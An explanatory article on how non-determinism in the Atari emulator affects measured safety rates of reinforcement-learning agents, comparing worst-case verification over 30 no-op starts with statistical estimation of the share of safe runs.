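# Safety rates of Atari agents across non-deterministic executions

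## How two runs of the same Atari agent come to differ

The safety rate of an Atari agent is the fraction of its complete games in which it never enters a state marked as unsafe. The agents are neural networks that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the game score as the reward. Researchers have used these games as a test bed since the early 2010s, mostly to compare scores. A smaller number have studied whether the agents also behave safely. They have found that a trained network can keep a gun from overheating in most of its games and overheat it in the rest, even though its weights no longer change.

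When two runs of the same agent differ, something other than the network's weights must have varied between them. On the Atari, the possible sources of variation are few enough to list, and the fraction of safe games is hard to interpret without knowing which of them were present.

### The emulator, the agent and the property

Nearly all of this research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced. ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator that reproduces the console's hardware in software. Stella produces 60 frames per second of game time, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent chooses from 18 joystick actions, including "do nothing", or no-op. ALE reads the score from the console's memory and gives the agent each change in score as a reward. It can also save and restore the emulator's complete state.

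An Atari game is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a reward, and a function $P(x, a, x')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ after action $a$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk, 2021), the central study of safety properties in these games, defines the state as the console's 128 bytes of memory together with some registers and timers. Memory alone is commonly treated as the state, but Nelson (2021) found in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* that this is incomplete for some games. Six of the 104 games that ALE then supported, including Pong and Breakout, use a paddle, a wheel whose position persists from frame to frame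 but is not stored in the console's memory. Two games of Pong with identical memory can therefore go differently under identical inputs.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. The simplest kind returns one action for each state; more generally, a policy returns a probability for each action. The agent sees only the screen, not the console's memory, and a single frame does not show which way anything is moving, so agents usually receive the last few frames together. Formally, one can treat the whole history of frames and actions as the state, which makes the problem an MDP again, though a very large one.

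An execution, or run, is the alternating sequence of states and actions from a starting state until the game ends or reaches a time limit. Giacobbe and colleagues set the limit at five minutes, or 18,000 frames.

A safety property is a set of states that the execution must never enter, however well the rest of the game goes. In the shooting game Assault, for example, a bar at the bottom of the screen shows the heat of the player's gun. If the player fires too often in a short time, the gun overheats and the player loses a life. The property Assault:overheat, one of 43 that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote, marks the states in which this happens as unsafe. Every other kind of death also lowers the life counter, so the researchers' program detects overheating by checking for pixels of particular colours in particular places on the screen. The property is easy to satisfy in principle, because even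 in the frame just before overheating, an agent can always stay safe by not firing.

### A console without chance

The Atari 2600 had no source of unpredictable numbers, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, yet people who played its games did not see the same game twice. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains why. Many games contained a linear feedback shift register, a row of bits that moves along by one place at each step while a simple formula on the old bits supplies the new one. The output looks random, but the whole sequence is fixed by the initial bits, which the programmer had to write into the cartridge. Programmers therefore let the register step forward once per frame, starting at the title screen. A human takes a slightly different time to press start each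 time, and at 60 steps per second a small difference in delay puts the register at a different point in its sequence. Other games drew on the player's actions during play. In Adventure, a bat steals objects and hides them around the game world, and in River Raid, the enemies move less predictably than they otherwise would.

A computer agent has no such hesitation. Put it in front of an emulator that always starts in the same state and the variation disappears. Write $x_t$ for the state at frame $t$ and $b_t$ for the action that the emulator executes. The game is then a fixed function $f$:

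$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, b_t)$$

If the policy is a deterministic function of what the agent has seen so far, and the emulator always executes the action the policy chose, two runs from the same starting state will be identical. Both show the same first frame, so the agent chooses the same first action, which leads to the same second state, and so on to the end. The agent's safety rate is therefore either 0 or 1.

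An agent can score well in a deterministic game by memorising a good sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues describe one such program, the Brute, which had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. Researchers began adding variation to make memorising fail, a motive unrelated to safety, and they did it in several incompatible ways.

In the equation, variation can enter through the starting state, the agent's choice of action after a given history, or a difference between the action the agent chose and the one the emulator executes.

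### Variation before the first move

The mildest intervention is the no-op start. Before the agent takes control, ALE sends a random number of "do nothing" inputs, which advance the game slightly and change the state of its shift register, if it has one. The number is drawn once per run, usually with every value equally likely. After these inputs, the game is as deterministic as before.

The range of the random wait at the start of a game has varied. Hausknecht and Stone used an ALE option that drew from 0 to 499 frames, or up to about eight seconds. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the common practice as 0 to 30 frames, or up to half a second. Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, which the Farama Foundation maintains along with ALE, currently draws from 1 to 30 (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*). A deterministic agent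 that meets 30 starting states can produce at most 30 different executions, however many times it runs.

Machado and colleagues note that initial no-ops, actions that do nothing, have no effect in Freeway. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a page of the ALE documentation, the screen stays frozen in eight games, including Bowling and Breakout, until the player presses a button. In those games, waiting can matter only if it changes something not shown on the screen, such as a running counter.

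Human starts begin runs further into the game. The researcher records a person playing, picks a number of moments from the recording, and starts each run of the agent from one of them at random. This too happens once per run, and the probabilities are known because the researcher chose both the list of moments and the way of drawing from it. The weakness is that results depend on the list. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where an agent can score 21 points in a full game but not when it starts late in one. Whether a run satisfies a safety property can also depend on the list. An Assault run that starts halfway through a recording has fewer frames in which the gun can overheat, and the gun may already be warm at the start.

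Memory initialisation also acts once, but nobody designed it as a test. When a real console powers up, its memory holds whatever values the chips settle into. In *startup values of the 2600*, a hobbyist forum thread, Omegamatrix found that the memory of several consoles did not start as all zeros, while a different machine with a 2600 adapter started with all zeros every time. The speedrunning site TASVideos explains that many games write fixed values into all the memory they use as soon as they launch, so the earlier contents make no difference. But if a game reads a byte before writing to it, the value left from power-up can affect play.

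Published accounts disagree on whether ALE always starts a game from the same state, mostly because they were written at different times. Machado and colleagues wrote in 2017 that ALE contains code to guarantee a single starting configuration. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Stella fills the memory at random, using a seed taken from the system clock. That same year, Nelson tested for determinism by counting the first 10,000 distinct states of each game with two search methods that must agree if the emulator is deterministic. Even with a patch that removed most of the non-determinism, the methods agreed on 93 of 103 games. In Assault, one of the ten exceptions, the counts differed slightly, implying averages of 4.51 and 4.55 new states per state.

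*The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*, a post released with the software in September 2021, traces differences between runs to some games' own random number generators, which the games seed from the state of the console. The developers had seen such differences, to varying degrees, in 20% of the supported games. Version 0.7 controls this effect, and the post calls the emulator "100% deterministic" from then on. Results from older versions may therefore include noise that the experimenter did not choose.

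### Variation during play

Frame skipping means that the agent decides only once every few frames and the emulator repeats the chosen action in between. With a fixed skip of 4, every action lasts four frames. With a random skip, the length is drawn again for each action, so runs can vary at every decision. In ALE, the random skip is set by a pair of numbers, which was (2, 5) in older environments. According to the ALE documentation, the range includes the lower number but not the upper, so an action lasts 2, 3 or 4 frames, each with probability one third. Giacobbe and colleagues give the lengths as 3, 4 or 5, but the documentation is the better authority on ALE's own setting. Both descriptions put an upper limit on the length, which matters most for a safety analysis because it keeps the list of possible outcomes at each decision short.

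Sticky actions have no such limit. At every frame, with a fixed probability $s$ called the stickiness, the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and executes the previous action again. If $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses and $b_t$ the one the emulator executes, the rule is

$$b_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-s \\ b_{t-1} & \text{with probability } s \end{cases}$$

The "previous action" is the action the emulator last executed, which may differ from the one the agent last chose. A complete description of the state must therefore include it.

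The rule fixes how long a change of mind takes to arrive. Say the emulator has been executing "fire", and the agent now chooses no-op and keeps choosing it. For exactly $k$ more frames of firing, the emulator has to stick $k$ times in a row and then not stick. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr(k \text{ repeats before the new action}) = s^k(1-s)$$

At the usual stickiness of $s = 0.25$, the new action is executed immediately with probability 0.75, after one repeat of the old action with probability 0.19, and after two with probability 0.05. The average delay is $s/(1-s)$, or a third of a frame. The 2017 preprint by Machado and colleagues gives the probability of $k$ repeats as $(1-s)^k s$, with $s$ and $1-s$ swapped. This is wrong because at $k=0$ it gives the new action a 25% chance of immediate execution, while the preprint's own rule gives 75%. The printed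 formula also gives an average delay of three frames, which is nine times too long.

A delay can be any length, but long ones are rare. A delay of five frames or more has probability $s^5$, about one in a thousand, so an agent that switches actions two thousand times in a game will have about two of them on average. In Assault, the agent may stop firing when its gun is one shot short of overheating. One time in four, the emulator executes "fire" once more. If that releases another shot, the run is unsafe even though the policy chose the right action in time.

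With a frame skip of 4, ALE makes the stickiness draw at each of the four frames. Once the new action goes through, further draws change nothing because the previous and current actions are the same. A decision is lost entirely only if all four draws stick, which has probability $s^4$, or 1 in 256.

Sticky actions also differ from a plain delay, in which the emulator holds the old action for a random number of frames whatever the agent does. Machado and colleagues illustrate this with Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Under sticky actions, the agent can switch to no-op before it lands on the edge square, and the old input will probably have stopped before it can send the agent off the edge. Under a plain delay, the old input continues until the delay runs out. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the value of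 0.25 was chosen because it was the highest at which human play-testers could not detect any lag.

Random action noise is a cruder method that replaces the agent's choice with a random legal action with a small probability, often written $\varepsilon$. It acts throughout the run, and its probabilities are known. If the replacement can be any of 18 actions, including the one the agent chose, a nominal 5% noise changes the action about 4.7% of the time. The method is popular partly because many agents already take occasional random actions during training in order to explore, a scheme called $\varepsilon$-greedy, and many published evaluations leave it switched on. Hausknecht and Stone pointed out that the value of $\varepsilon$ alone does not specify whether the random action replaces the chosen one or follows it, or whether the agent is told what happened. They saw no clean way to build the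 scheme into ALE and suggested, as the least bad option, a standard value that researchers would implement and report themselves.

Sticky actions add randomness to the game only through the player's actions. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark that sorts environments by their type of randomness, puts them in a class that can affect only the parts of the state that the player's actions can influence. An enemy in Assault can therefore move differently between two runs with sticky actions only if its movement depends, directly or indirectly, on what the player did.

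Two runs can also differ because the agent itself acts randomly. Some learning algorithms produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action, and the agent samples from that distribution at every decision. This randomness lasts for the whole run, and the network outputs the exact probabilities. The same network becomes deterministic if the experimenter always takes the most probable action. Giacobbe and colleagues treat all their agents as deterministic. One of the algorithms they compare, A3C, learns action probabilities, so treating its agent as deterministic requires a fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a single action. Naming the network without stating how the agent picks its actions describes only part of the policy.

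The last source of variation is the arithmetic on the graphics processor, which adds long lists of numbers in parallel. Because floating-point numbers have limited precision, the order of addition can change the last digits of the sum. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone studied this effect in the training of DQN, the first deep network to play many Atari games well. When they controlled every other source of variation, the processor's arithmetic alone made training runs diverge. Once they also switched the processor to deterministic operations, repeated runs on the same machine were identical, but the same code gave different results on different hardware.

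This evidence concerns training, where tiny differences feed back into millions of weight updates. During play the weights stay fixed, and a difference in the last digit matters only when two actions have almost equal scores. That should be uncommon, but a run has thousands of decisions, and a single changed action can change the rest of the game. This can happen at any point in a run, and its probability is unknown.

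### What a name such as "v5" switches on

Most researchers select an environment by name and use the noise settings that come with it, instead of configuring each source of noise themselves. In April 2025, ALE version 0.11 reduced the number of registered versions of each game to two, but users can recreate the older ones by hand.

| Environment | Frame skip | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|
| ALE/Assault-v5 (current) | 4 | 0.25 |
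| AssaultNoFrameskip-v4 (current) | 1 (no skipping) | 0 |
| Assault-v0 (older) | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.25 |
| Assault-v4 (older) | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0 |

v5 adds randomness at every frame, and NoFrameskip-v4 adds none. No-op starts come from a separate Gymnasium wrapper that many researchers use around the environment. With that wrapper, NoFrameskip-v4 varies only in its starting state, while v5 varies at the start and throughout the run. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends combining no-op starts with randomness throughout the run to prevent agents from relying on memorised sequences.

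Two researchers who both write "Assault, default settings" may have measured different things, because defaults vary even within the current software. The interface that runs many copies of a game in parallel has a default stickiness of 0, a frame skip of 4 and up to 30 no-ops, according to Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* record that the v5 frame skip changed from 5 to 4 in February 2022.

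### Possible runs and probable runs

Non-determinism means that the same agent and game can produce more than one execution. Randomness means that each possible execution also has a probability. No-op starts, human starts, random frame skips, sticky actions, action noise and sampled policies have probabilities because someone wrote them into the program. The contents of memory at power-up, the moment a person presses start and the rounding in a graphics processor are non-deterministic too, but they have no built-in probabilities.

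A safety rate needs the weights. For a deterministic agent with no-op starts it is

$$\text{safety rate} = \sum_i p_i\, z_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of starting after $i$ no-ops, and $z_i$ is 1 if the run from that start is safe and 0 if it is not. Suppose an Assault agent is safe from 27 of the 30 starts with 0 to 29 no-ops and overheats its gun after 0, 4 and 11. If all 30 are equally likely, the rate is 0.90. Gymnasium draws from 1 to 30 instead. The unsafe start at 0 then drops out and an untested one at 30 comes in, and the rate is 0.93 or 0.90, depending on how that last run goes. If the no-ops stand in for a person who nearly always presses start within a tenth of a second, the starts at 0 and 4 carry much more weight and the rate could be far lower. Neither the agent nor the game has changed between these figures.

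With sticky actions, the sum has too many terms to write out, because a run of 18,000 frames has up to $2^{18000}$ patterns of sticking and not sticking. Each pattern still has a weight, and the emulator draws patterns according to these weights, so repeated runs give an estimate of the probability. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, and a run with the same seed repeats exactly, so the probability refers to runs that each use a fresh seed.

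Where no probabilities exist, an experimenter can still assign some, for instance by treating every pattern of start-up memory as equally likely. The resulting safety rate then depends on that assumption as much as on the agent. The assumption has little support from real consoles if one of Omegamatrix's machines always starts with zeros in memory and the others do not.

We can check whether every execution is safe using only the list of possible executions, without their probabilities. In the Assault example, the run after 4 no-ops is unsafe, so not every execution is safe under either way of drawing the start, whether that run has a probability of one in thirty or one in a million.

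## Requiring the property in every execution

Under the stricter of two ways of judging these agents, an agent is safe only if it has no unsafe executions. An agent that overheats its gun in one game out of thirty fails, as does one that overheats it in all thirty. This is the usual standard in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and it follows from how the field defines a property.

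Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and it holds for a program if every sequence the program can produce belongs to the set. A property therefore does not hold for a program that satisfies it in only 97% of executions.

A safety property forbids some "bad thing", and the bad thing has to be something that no later event can repair. Write $\sigma$ for an execution, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states and $\beta$ for any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if

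$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

An execution that breaks the property does so at a definite point, and no continuation from that point brings it back into $P$. Once the gun in Assault has overheated, for example, the run is unsafe whatever the agent does later. This also makes the property simple to check, because a program monitoring the game can stop at the first unsafe state.

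### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Researchers train agents for strong average performance and rank training methods by average score, so an agent can make up for a low score in one game with a high score in the next. Safety-critical applications such as driving need a guarantee about the worst case, which a high average does not provide. Giacobbe and colleagues argue for a worst-case standard for this reason.

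Whatever fixed penalty the designer sets for a safety violation, an agent that commits the violation rarely enough can still have a higher average score than one that is always safe. For example, two imaginary agents each have 30 equally likely starts. One is always safe and scores 960 points every time. The other scores 1,000 points in 29 runs but overheats its gun and scores nothing in the remaining run. The unsafe agent has the higher average, 967 points against 960. A penalty for overheating reverses the order only if it exceeds 200 points. If the agent overheated its gun in one of 3,000 starts instead of one of 30, the penalty would have to exceed 119,000 points.

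Researchers still compare Atari agents by averages. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, a 2026 paper on Atari learning methods, takes each training run's mean score over the last tenth of training and summarises the runs with several statistics. One is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters before averaging. This is sensible for comparing learning methods, because one unusual training run should not decide the ranking, but answering a worst-case question requires the bottom quarter.

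A more careful approach is to separate safety from the score with a constrained Markov decision process, in which unsafe states carry a cost and the agent maximises its score while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, object that limiting an expected value does not guarantee that unsafe events never happen. If each overheating has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05 per game, an agent can overheat its gun in one game out of twenty and still comply. Their own method is stricter because it limits the probability that a run is ever unsafe to a number $\epsilon$ that the user chooses, but it still allows some unsafe runs.

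Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, allow none. Their condition is

$$\Pr[\,s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\,] = 1$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failure states. They call this categorical avoidance, as opposed to avoidance with high probability, and describe it as the limiting case of a constrained process whose budget is exactly zero. With finitely many possible executions, each of positive probability, the condition amounts to saying that every execution is safe. Oh and colleagues have in mind systems where a single failure would be a catastrophe. Engineers of such systems often write down the operating conditions under which a given kind of failure should never occur, and a limit on expected cost cannot express "never".

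The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues against treating safety as one more term in the reward, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic and may not translate into a smooth numerical penalty. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that, in practice, a purely statistical guarantee of safety takes an unrealistic amount of data, even when the learned policy is safe. A proof that covers all executions would avoid the need for that data, provided someone can find one.

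The worst-case standard is reasonable only where some policy could meet it. Oh and colleagues build this into their theory by defining the largest set of states from which a policy can avoid failure forever and assuming that every run starts inside that set. Assault:overheat meets the condition easily, since an agent can avoid overheating its gun by never firing. It is much less obvious that a player can get through a whole game of Assault without losing a life, and "don't lose a life" is the most common kind of property that Giacobbe and colleagues test.

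### Forty-three properties

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote their 43 properties by hand and call the choice highly subjective. They believe a highly reliable and robust agent should satisfy all of them at all times. They also conjecture that satisfying the properties helps an agent score well. If so, training on the score alone might be enough to teach an agent to satisfy them.

*bounded-prescience*, the code repository of Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, contains a table of properties for games listed alphabetically from Alien to Jamesbond. Of its 33 distinct entries, 18 forbid losing a life. The rest each forbid an event specific to one game, such as being hit by a car in Freeway, running out of fuel in Gravitar, having a carrot eaten in Gopher, or losing a life in Frostbite because time ran out.

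Some properties test skill more than safety. Bowling:no-strike marks any state in which the player fails to score a strike as unsafe, so a single throw that isn't a strike violates it. It is still a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because the missed strike happens at a definite point and can't be undone. Their definition doesn't require the "bad thing" to be severe. A count of violated properties therefore gives a missed strike the same weight as an overheated gun, and the total is hard to interpret without the breakdown by difficulty.

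To check a property, a program must classify each state as safe or unsafe. The console's memory contains the relevant information, but Giacobbe and colleagues found it difficult to interpret even for simple properties. They instead wrote three kinds of program, called labelling functions, that use the history of actions, the screen images, the life counter and the rewards.

The life-count labelling function is the easiest to write. ALE provides the number of lives remaining, and the function labels a state unsafe if that number is lower than in the previous state.

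Reward-based labelling works when the event can be detected from the score. In Boxing, a player loses points only when the opponent lands a hit, and loses by knockout after 100 hits. The function adds up the negative rewards and labels the state unsafe when the total reaches −100.

Pixel labelling covers events that can't be identified from lives or score. For example, one function checks a colour to detect overheating in Assault, and others track an object across the screen. Atari graphics are simple enough for this to run in real time, but Giacobbe and colleagues say these functions took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

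The full paper calls the Boxing rule above no-enemy-ko, but the repository uses that name for a different property. In the repository, an agent violates Boxing:knock-out if it gets knocked out, and violates no-enemy-ko if the match ends without it knocking out its opponent. Anyone who looks up the rule's results under the paper's name will therefore find results for the wrong property.

Giacobbe and colleagues defined two classes of properties to help with interpretation. A property is *shallow* if recent actions always cause its violations. Whenever a run reaches an unsafe state, a strategy for staying safe must have existed in some state at most 10 frames (a sixth of a second) earlier. Assault:overheat is shallow, and so is DoubleDunk:out-of-bounds, which forbids stepping off the court in a basketball game, because the player could have stayed on the court by moving the other way a few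 frames earlier. An agent that violates a shallow property therefore had a chance to avoid the violation.

A property is *minimal* if an agent has to satisfy it to score even 10% of the human reference level. Bowling:no-hit, which forbids missing all the pins, is minimal but far from shallow, because the agent makes a wide throw hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins.

### Thirty starts, thirty runs

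Giacobbe and colleagues got a definite answer for each agent and property by choosing no-op starts as the only source of variation, which makes the number of possible executions small enough to run them all.

Let $s_0$ be the state in which the emulator starts the game, and let $s_{i+1}$ be the state that follows $s_i$ after one no-op. The set of starting states is

$$I = \{s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{29}\}$$

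The argument then has four steps.

1. Only the number of no-ops varies, so the agent takes over in one of these 30 states.
2. The policy and the game are both deterministic, so each start leads to a single path.
3. Each path is finite, because it ends at game over or at the five-minute limit.
4. Every state that the agent can reach therefore lies on one of 30 finite paths. If the labelling function finds no unsafe state on any of them, no execution is unsafe. If it finds one, the property fails.

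The 30 runs cover every possible execution, so the result needs no confidence bound. Computer scientists call this method explicit-state exploration because the program visits the reachable states one by one instead of reasoning about them through equations. Most earlier methods for verifying neural networks needed equations for both the network and its environment. An Atari game's rules exist as code in the cartridge and the emulator rather than as equations, so Giacobbe and colleagues ran the game.

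The analyses take a modest amount of computation. Checking one agent against one property takes at most 30 runs of 18,000 frames, or two and a half hours of game time. The study's 301 such analyses come to 9,030 runs, which would take at most 31 days at the console's own speed, and an emulator can run much faster.

There would be more than 30 possible executions if other parts of the system were also random. If the emulator fills its memory at random, as Giacobbe and colleagues describe, there is a single $s_0$ only for a fixed seed, so the argument holds only for that seed. Any remaining non-determinism of the kind Nelson found in Assault would also allow executions outside the 30.

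### What the agents did

To find strong agents, Giacobbe and colleagues gathered 29 learning algorithms and ranked them by the number of games in which each placed among the top five. They then kept only those with published agents that were already trained and benchmarked, so that mistakes in their own training could not affect the results. This left Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow, and they added DQN for comparison. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, making seven agents in total. All five algorithms date from 2015 to 2018, so the results do not cover more recent ones.

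All 30 runs were safe in 72 of the 301 analyses (24%). The table breaks this down by how many agents satisfied each property. Its last two columns follow from the published totals.

| Agents that satisfied the property | Properties | Analyses | Analyses with all 30 runs safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Some | 15 | 105 | 44 |
| None | 24 | 168 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 301 | 72 |

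An agent counts as violating a property if any of its 30 runs is unsafe. Each agent therefore failed at least once on each of the 24 properties in the bottom row, but the row does not show how often.

A property's difficulty for a human player was a poor predictor of whether agents would satisfy it. Some agents never lost a life in any of their runs of a game, while every agent overheated its gun in Assault from at least one start. Three shallow properties were each violated by at least one agent. Of the four properties that all seven agents satisfied, three were minimal. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that the reward in these games measures progress but does not fully capture safety, so agents learn to satisfy the properties they need to score and satisfy the others only by luck.

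In all but a few analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Giacobbe and colleagues infer that agents satisfy properties "in a Boolean fashion" and that the properties are insensitive to non-deterministic noise. The first inference fits the data well, but the second goes too far, because the only noise in the experiment was a wait of at most half a second before play began. A game that the wait doesn't affect, such as Freeway, will give 0 or 30 safe runs for any agent.

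Agents with higher scores also tended to be safer. The correlation between reward and the number of safe runs was $r = 0.69$, so differences in reward account for about 48% of the variation in safety ($0.69^2 \approx 0.48$). If the calculation uses one point per agent, there are only seven points, and the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.95. Part of the correlation is also to be expected, because several labelling functions compute their labels from the score, and a player who loses a life usually loses points or time too. The correlation is some evidence that better players are safer on average, but it gives no reason to expect the best player to be safe.

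Other experiments gave similar results. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to cross a small grid on which it could slip into lava. Without protection, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. On Atari, two implementations of DQN, from the collections Atari Zoo and ChainerRL, differed noticeably in safety. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on "contingent, opaque and poorly understood factors".

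Giacobbe and colleagues give a much milder summary in their conclusion: "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time", with relatively rare violations remaining. This is hard to reconcile with their own counts. DQN had no safe run on at least 26 of the 43 properties, so it satisfied at most 17 even once. IQN, which had the most safe runs of any agent, had none on at least 21. The claim could just about be true for IQN if it was safe in more than half its runs on all of the other 22. Giacobbe and colleagues also report that no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%.

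The sentence could be true if we counted frames instead of runs, but a safety property applies to whole executions. On the worst-case view, an agent that overheats its gun once in five minutes has failed, even though it spends nearly all of its 18,000 frames in safe states. Elsewhere in the paper, Giacobbe and colleagues write that most of their properties are consistently violated. Another copy of the repository, *bounded prescience*, lists the paper under the title "Deep RL Does Not Learn to be Safe". Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) reused the labels in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* and also described the agents as consistently violating the constraints. The counts support this description, since agents that were safe in most runs and unsafe in a few were the exception in this study.

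### How far "every execution" reaches

Whether a property holds in every execution depends on which executions are included. In these experiments, they are the runs that begin after 0 to 29 no-ops, last up to five minutes and have no randomness during play. With sticky actions, there would be far too many executions to run them all.

When a property must hold in every execution, adding a single start can change the verdict from satisfied to violated. The experiments in the full paper used 30 starts, but the conference poster by Giacobbe and colleagues describes a wait of 0 to 30 frames, which makes 31. An agent that is safe from the first 30 starts but overheats its gun from the last would satisfy the property under the paper's description and violate it under the poster's. Its estimated safety rate would fall only from 100% to 97%.

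Because of the five-minute time limit, a run that would have become unsafe in its sixth minute counts as safe. Five minutes is short for Atari research, since the 2026 study of discovered options lets each game run for up to 30 minutes. The limit matters most for properties such as not losing a life, in games that get harder as they go on. Oh and colleagues require safety at all times, with no end point, which is much stronger than requiring it for five minutes.

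The method also does not test situations that these agents never reached. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a formal analysis of hundreds of trained networks that had near-perfect results in ordinary testing. None was safe on every possible input. That requirement may be too strict, since many of those inputs might never occur in use. Checking only the states on 30 paths has the opposite problem, because a slightly different start could take the agent to a state outside those paths.

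A labelling function can record an unsafe run as safe if its pixel check misses an overheated gun, or a safe run as unsafe if it reacts to the wrong patch of colour. Under a worst-case standard, a single false alarm among up to 540,000 frames is enough to record a violation. False alarms could explain one unsafe run in 30, but they are unlikely to explain extreme results such as 30 out of 30 unless the function is wrong about something that happens in every game.

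The study's full paper, its poster and the extended abstract that Giacobbe and colleagues published at the AAMAS conference also differ in their details.

| Version | Properties | Games | Agents | No-op starts | A property is "minimal" if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 43 | 30 or 31 | 7 | 30 | an agent needs it to reach 10% of the human score |
| Extended abstract | 42 | 31 | 6 | no number given | random agents satisfy it more than half the time |
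| Poster | 42 | 31 | 6 | 31 | random agents satisfy it |

The repository mentions nine agents. The main result holds despite these changes, since both the full paper and the extended abstract report 24 properties that every agent violated and four that every agent satisfied. The two versions differ in how impressive those four look. In the extended abstract, they are exactly the minimal properties. According to the poster, these are not missing all the pins in Bowling, not getting knocked out in Boxing, not losing in Boxing, and not losing in Fishing Derby. If an agent that presses buttons at random usually satisfies these properties, a trained agent's perfect record on them is weak evidence that it learned anything about safety from training.

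Most of these limits weaken the 72 positive results far more than the 229 negative ones. One unsafe run shows that not every execution is safe, and only a labelling error could overturn that result, since testing more starts, more minutes or more sources of noise would not make the run safe. Thirty safe runs prove the property only for those runs, and the agent could still be unsafe on the 31st start or in the sixth minute.

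Requiring safety in every execution also does not show how often an agent is safe. An agent that is safe in 29 of 30 runs and an agent that is safe in none both count as violating the property. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore also recorded the fraction of safe runs. If the 30 starts are equally likely, this fraction is the exact safety rate for their noise model and time limit, because the 30 runs are all the possible executions under those conditions.

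## Estimating the share of executions that are safe

The second way of judging agents is to estimate the share of their executions that are safe, instead of requiring every execution to be safe. Sticky actions allow too many executions to play them all, but a random sample is easy to play. If 950 of 1,000 sampled executions are safe, the agent's safety rate is probably close to 95%, and we can calculate the margin of error.

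The method's main attraction is that it needs only a simulator that plays the game under a stated noise model and a program that labels each run as safe or unsafe. Researchers don't have to write equations for the game or look inside the network. The number of runs required for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of possible executions, so a game with $2^{18000}$ patterns of sticky actions takes no more runs than one with a thousand possible starts.

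An estimate also distinguishes between agents that all fail a worst-case test. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* makes this argument about neural networks in general. It estimates the probability that a network violates a property when its inputs follow a stated distribution. If violations are possible, this probability measures how robust the network is, whereas formal verification would only show that the property doesn't hold.

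The estimate comes with a bound on its error, so a test with few runs produces a visibly wide range. The bound covers only sampling error, which arises because the test does not include every possible run. More runs will not correct the bias from a pixel check that misses overheated guns.

### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists call this approach statistical model checking. Ordinary model checking explores every state of a system, but large systems have too many states to store. Statistical model checking samples random executions, checks whether each one satisfies the property, and estimates the share that do, with error bounds. It works on any system that a computer can execute, including an Atari emulator.

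A system can be sampled only if every choice in it has a probability. A Markov decision process leaves the player's action unspecified, but a trained network can supply it, because it picks an action in every state. Gros and colleagues built *deep statistical model checking* on this idea, treating the network as a black box. They tested it on Racetrack, a simple driving game on a grid, where the car has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The project's web page, Perspicuous Computing's *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, shows a map of the track coloured by the chance of reaching the goal safely from each cell. Low values in a region are a sign that the network needs more training there. The researchers later ran such checks at regular intervals during training to focus it on the weak regions.

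Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, point out that the method of Gros and colleagues requires a formal model of the problem that a computer can run. Gros and colleagues' tool reads models written in the JANI language, and nobody has a JANI model of Assault. This is a limit of the tool more than of the statistics, because estimating a safety rate requires only sampled runs, which the emulator supplies. Since ALE can save and restore its state, a researcher could also imitate the Racetrack map by starting many runs from selected moments, such as when the gun is already warm.

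### From labelled runs to an interval

Let $X_i$ be 1 if run $i$ is safe and 0 if it is not. After $m$ runs, the estimate of the true safety rate $p$ is the average label:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} X_i$$

The runs must be independent and use the same agent, noise model and time limit. With sticky actions, independence requires a new random seed for each run.

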